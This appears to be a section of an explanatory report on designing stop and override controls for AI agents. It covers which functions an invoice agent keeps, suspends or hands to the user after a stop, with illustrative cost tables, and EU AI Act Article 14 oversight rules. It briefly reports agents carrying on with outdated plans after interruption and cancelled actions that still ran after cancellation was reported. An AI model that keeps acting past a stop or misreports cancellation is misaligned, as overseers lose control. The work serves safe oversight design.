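The same reasoning can help decide whether, after a stop, the agent keeps a function, nobody performs it for a while, or the user takes it over. Each choice has three expected downsides: errors, delay (including the user's time), and mistaken beliefs about who is doing the job. The comparison below uses invented numbers to illustrate this and is not a published method.

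For sending the remaining 120 invoices, suppose that each wrong invoice costs £5 to put right.

- **Keep:** There is an 80 per cent chance that the rest are wrong too, which gives an expected £480 of errors. There is also a 90 per cent chance that the user believes the sending has stopped, and acting on that belief would cost £50.
- **Suspend:** A short delay costs £5. There is a 10 per cent chance that the user expects the agent to resume by itself, and the longer delay would cost £60.
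- **Pass:** Sending 120 invoices by hand takes four hours at £20 an hour, and the user gets 2 per cent of them wrong. There is a 10 per cent chance of a £50 misunderstanding about what the agent still does.

| Sending | Errors | Delay | Mistaken belief | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | £480 | £0 | £45 | £525 |
| Suspend | £0 | £5 | £6 | £11 |
| Pass | £12 | £80 | £5 | £97 |

Suspending the agent is much cheaper than letting it continue, and small changes in the estimates would not alter that. Even without the costs of mistaken beliefs, continuing would be cheaper only if the chance of further errors were below 1 per cent. The delay would have to cost more than about £500 to make continuing cheaper, and it might if the invoices have a legal deadline.

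The duplicate check comes out differently. Suppose the user sends 90 invoices by hand, and three of them would be duplicates costing £10 each.

- **Keep:** The check covers the user's invoices and catches 90 per cent of duplicates. False alarms cost £1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the user doesn't know it is running and spends £10 of time repeating its work.
- **Suspend:** All three duplicates go out. There is a 50 per cent chance that the user assumes the check is on, takes less care and sends two more.
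- **Pass:** The user spends 45 minutes checking, at £20 an hour, and catches 70 per cent of duplicates. There is a 20 per cent chance that they don't realise this is now their job, which would let through the £21 of duplicates they would have caught.

| Checking for duplicates | Errors | Delay | Mistaken belief | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | £3 | £1 | £1 | £5 |
| Suspend | £30 | £0 | £10 | £40 |
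| Pass | £9 | £15 | £4 | £28 |

The probabilities of a mistaken belief are the hardest numbers to justify. The 50 per cent is loosely based on drivers, who were split almost evenly in their beliefs about functions they hadn't touched, and users of agents could be better or worse informed. The check should stay on even if every user knew exactly what was running, because it uses few resources and does no harm. It should only warn, though, because it could do harm if it were able to block the user's corrections.

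### The invoice agent, function by function

The table extends this reasoning to the whole invoice example. It separates goals from planning and adds saved state, the agent's record of its progress.

| Function | After the user presses stop | Reason | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Pass to the user | Only the user knows what should change | Direct evidence from web agents |
| Planning | Suspend, though the agent can propose a new plan if asked | The old plan relies on the wrong tax rate | Direct evidence from web agents |
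| Reading the accounts | Stay with the agent | It helps to find the error and changes nothing | Argument alone |
| Sending | Suspend until the user chooses who sends | Nobody can unsend an invoice, and a short delay costs little | Direct evidence from people checking agents' work |
| Checking for duplicates | Stay with the agent and cover the user's invoices | The user may not know that it needs doing | Analogy from vehicles |
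| Keeping a log | Stay with the agent and include the user's changes | The agent needs to know about them at handback | Direct evidence from coding agents |
| Credentials | Suspend the agent's permission to send, but not the user's | The user needs email to send corrections | Analogy from vehicles (aircraft) |
| Background jobs | Suspend any that affect other people, and list the rest | A job can send invoices after the agent has stopped | Direct evidence from agent toolkits |
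| Saved state | Stay with the agent, which must check it before resuming | The user may have changed the work | Direct evidence from web and coding agents |

"Direct evidence" means that someone has tested software agents, or people using them, on the point that matters most for that row, not that anyone has compared the different fates. For goals, planning and saved state, the main evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who found that even capable web agents often continue with outdated assumptions after an interruption. This is a good reason not to let an agent carry on with its old plan, but they didn't test whether users would do better planning for themselves.

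The case for suspending the agent's ability to send invoices depends on how long people take to find a mistake, which was about four minutes in the study of Magentic-UI. Asking the user after each invoice has gone out wouldn't help, because sending is irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

For background jobs, Khan found that cancelled actions could still take effect after the program had reported the cancellation. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) similarly warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. But this doesn't justify ending every job. If the choice depended on whom each job affects, the retry job would stop and a programmer's test server would keep running.

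The two analogies, emergency braking and the 737 MAX's cutout switches, are weaker evidence. They show that a protection can be worth keeping after an override and that one switch shouldn't also disable the person's means of repair, but they don't show how an office worker would respond to a duplicate warning. Reading has the least support. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* treats looking at the work as safe, but that is its designers' judgement rather than a finding.

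### When pausing is costly

Suppose an agent is repairing an online shop after a server failure. It has moved half of the customers to a backup server when an engineer sees an odd command and presses stop. If everything halts, the other half can't use the shop, and the company loses £200 a minute. If the engineer takes four and a half minutes to understand the situation, the company loses £900, and the delay column now outweighs the others.

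Perez compares this kind of problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. In the shop's case, the agent should start no new repairs, but the functions that keep the backup server running should continue. The agent may also need to finish its current step if leaving it half done would be worse.

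The engineers can prepare for a slow response by setting a rule beforehand, such as "If I press stop and don't answer within two minutes, restore the last working version." This is the strategy H(2)A, except that the agent's part is a single action that the engineers have tested. The rule doesn't let the agent decide that the stop was a mistake. The engineers also need a second control that halts everything at once, in case restoring the old version is doing the damage.

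The invoice table therefore doesn't apply unchanged to other tasks. An agent should suspend actions that affect other people only when waiting would do little harm, and before anyone presses stop, designers have to work out which delays would do more.

### When the user types a password

If the user takes over the agent's browser and logs in to the company's bank, two functions in the table could expose the password. An agent that keeps reading the screen could capture it in a screenshot, and one that logs the user's changes could record each key press.

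The agent could detect sensitive pages and stop viewing the screen. Feng and colleagues point out that detection must be reliable, because a single miss exposes the information, but that triggering it too often interrupts the work. Suspending screenshots and key-press recording for the whole takeover is safer, because the agent then doesn't have to recognise a password box.

The agent loses some information this way, but it can read the accounts afterwards and ask about anything that is still unclear. The duplicate check can keep running throughout because it can get the list of sent invoices from the accounting system without access to the screen.

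The table's "reading" row therefore covers two functions that should be separated. The agent can keep reading the accounts, but it should stop watching the user's screen. The log can note that the user logged in at 10.42 without recording what they typed. At handback, the user should also decide whether the agent can use the bank login, since a user who types a password to check one payment hasn't given the agent permission to make other payments.

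### When the correction is small

If the user only wants to add the accountant to future emails, pausing the emails and revoking the agent's permissions would be excessive. Users who had to restart the agent after every small request might stop making such requests.

*Serving a Revisable World* (2026) considers a similar correction to a coding agent. The agent is changing how a program communicates with other software when the user asks it to leave that part alone and change only the internal code. The system should stop following the old plan at once and withhold any output from it that hasn't yet reached the user. But the agent has already processed the program's files, and the system can keep that work because it is just as useful for the new plan.

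The invoice agent could likewise hold the next email briefly, add the accountant to the plan, and continue with the same customer list and tax calculations. Because agents often continue with outdated assumptions, it should show the person the updated draft of the next invoice before sending it.

When a user corrects an agent mid-task, the agent should check whether the correction affects anything it has already done and can't undo. Even a short correction can do so. If the agent is sending invoices and the user writes "The tax rate should be 20 per cent", 80 customers may already have a wrong invoice, so the agent should suspend sending and tell the user. If the correction doesn't affect anything irreversible, the agent can make the change and carry on.

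The person needs separate controls for corrections and stops. A correction lets the agent assess how much of the task the change affects, but pressing stop always suspends sending, whatever the agent concludes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, the law will require a way to stop or override the AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of what the Act calls high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

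- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state"

They must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the necessary controls depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

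The phrase "safe state" in Article 14 leaves room for a system to finish a step before halting, as with the chemical plant, but the article doesn't specify which functions should continue. It doesn't mention background jobs, logs or credentials, although a stop button that left the retry job sending wrong invoices would hardly bring the agent to a safe halt. The right to reverse an output also doesn't let a person recall an email that has already been sent.

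Perez explains that the provider, the company that supplies the system, must build in these controls. The deployer, the organisation that uses it, must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez criticises the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. The Act still goes further than most rules. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, only seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those covered stopping an AI system in operation. The three are the Act and two others, from South Korea and Vietnam.

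Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, covers specified uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in those areas is high-risk. The second group, under Annex I, is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The invoice agent probably belongs to neither group, but an agent that chose which job applicants to interview would probably be high-risk.

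The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the second group slightly by explaining that AI meant solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or helping users doesn't count as performing a safety function. It also postponed the requirements, taking effect six days before Annex III systems would have had to start complying on 2 August 2026.

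| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly from then on. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
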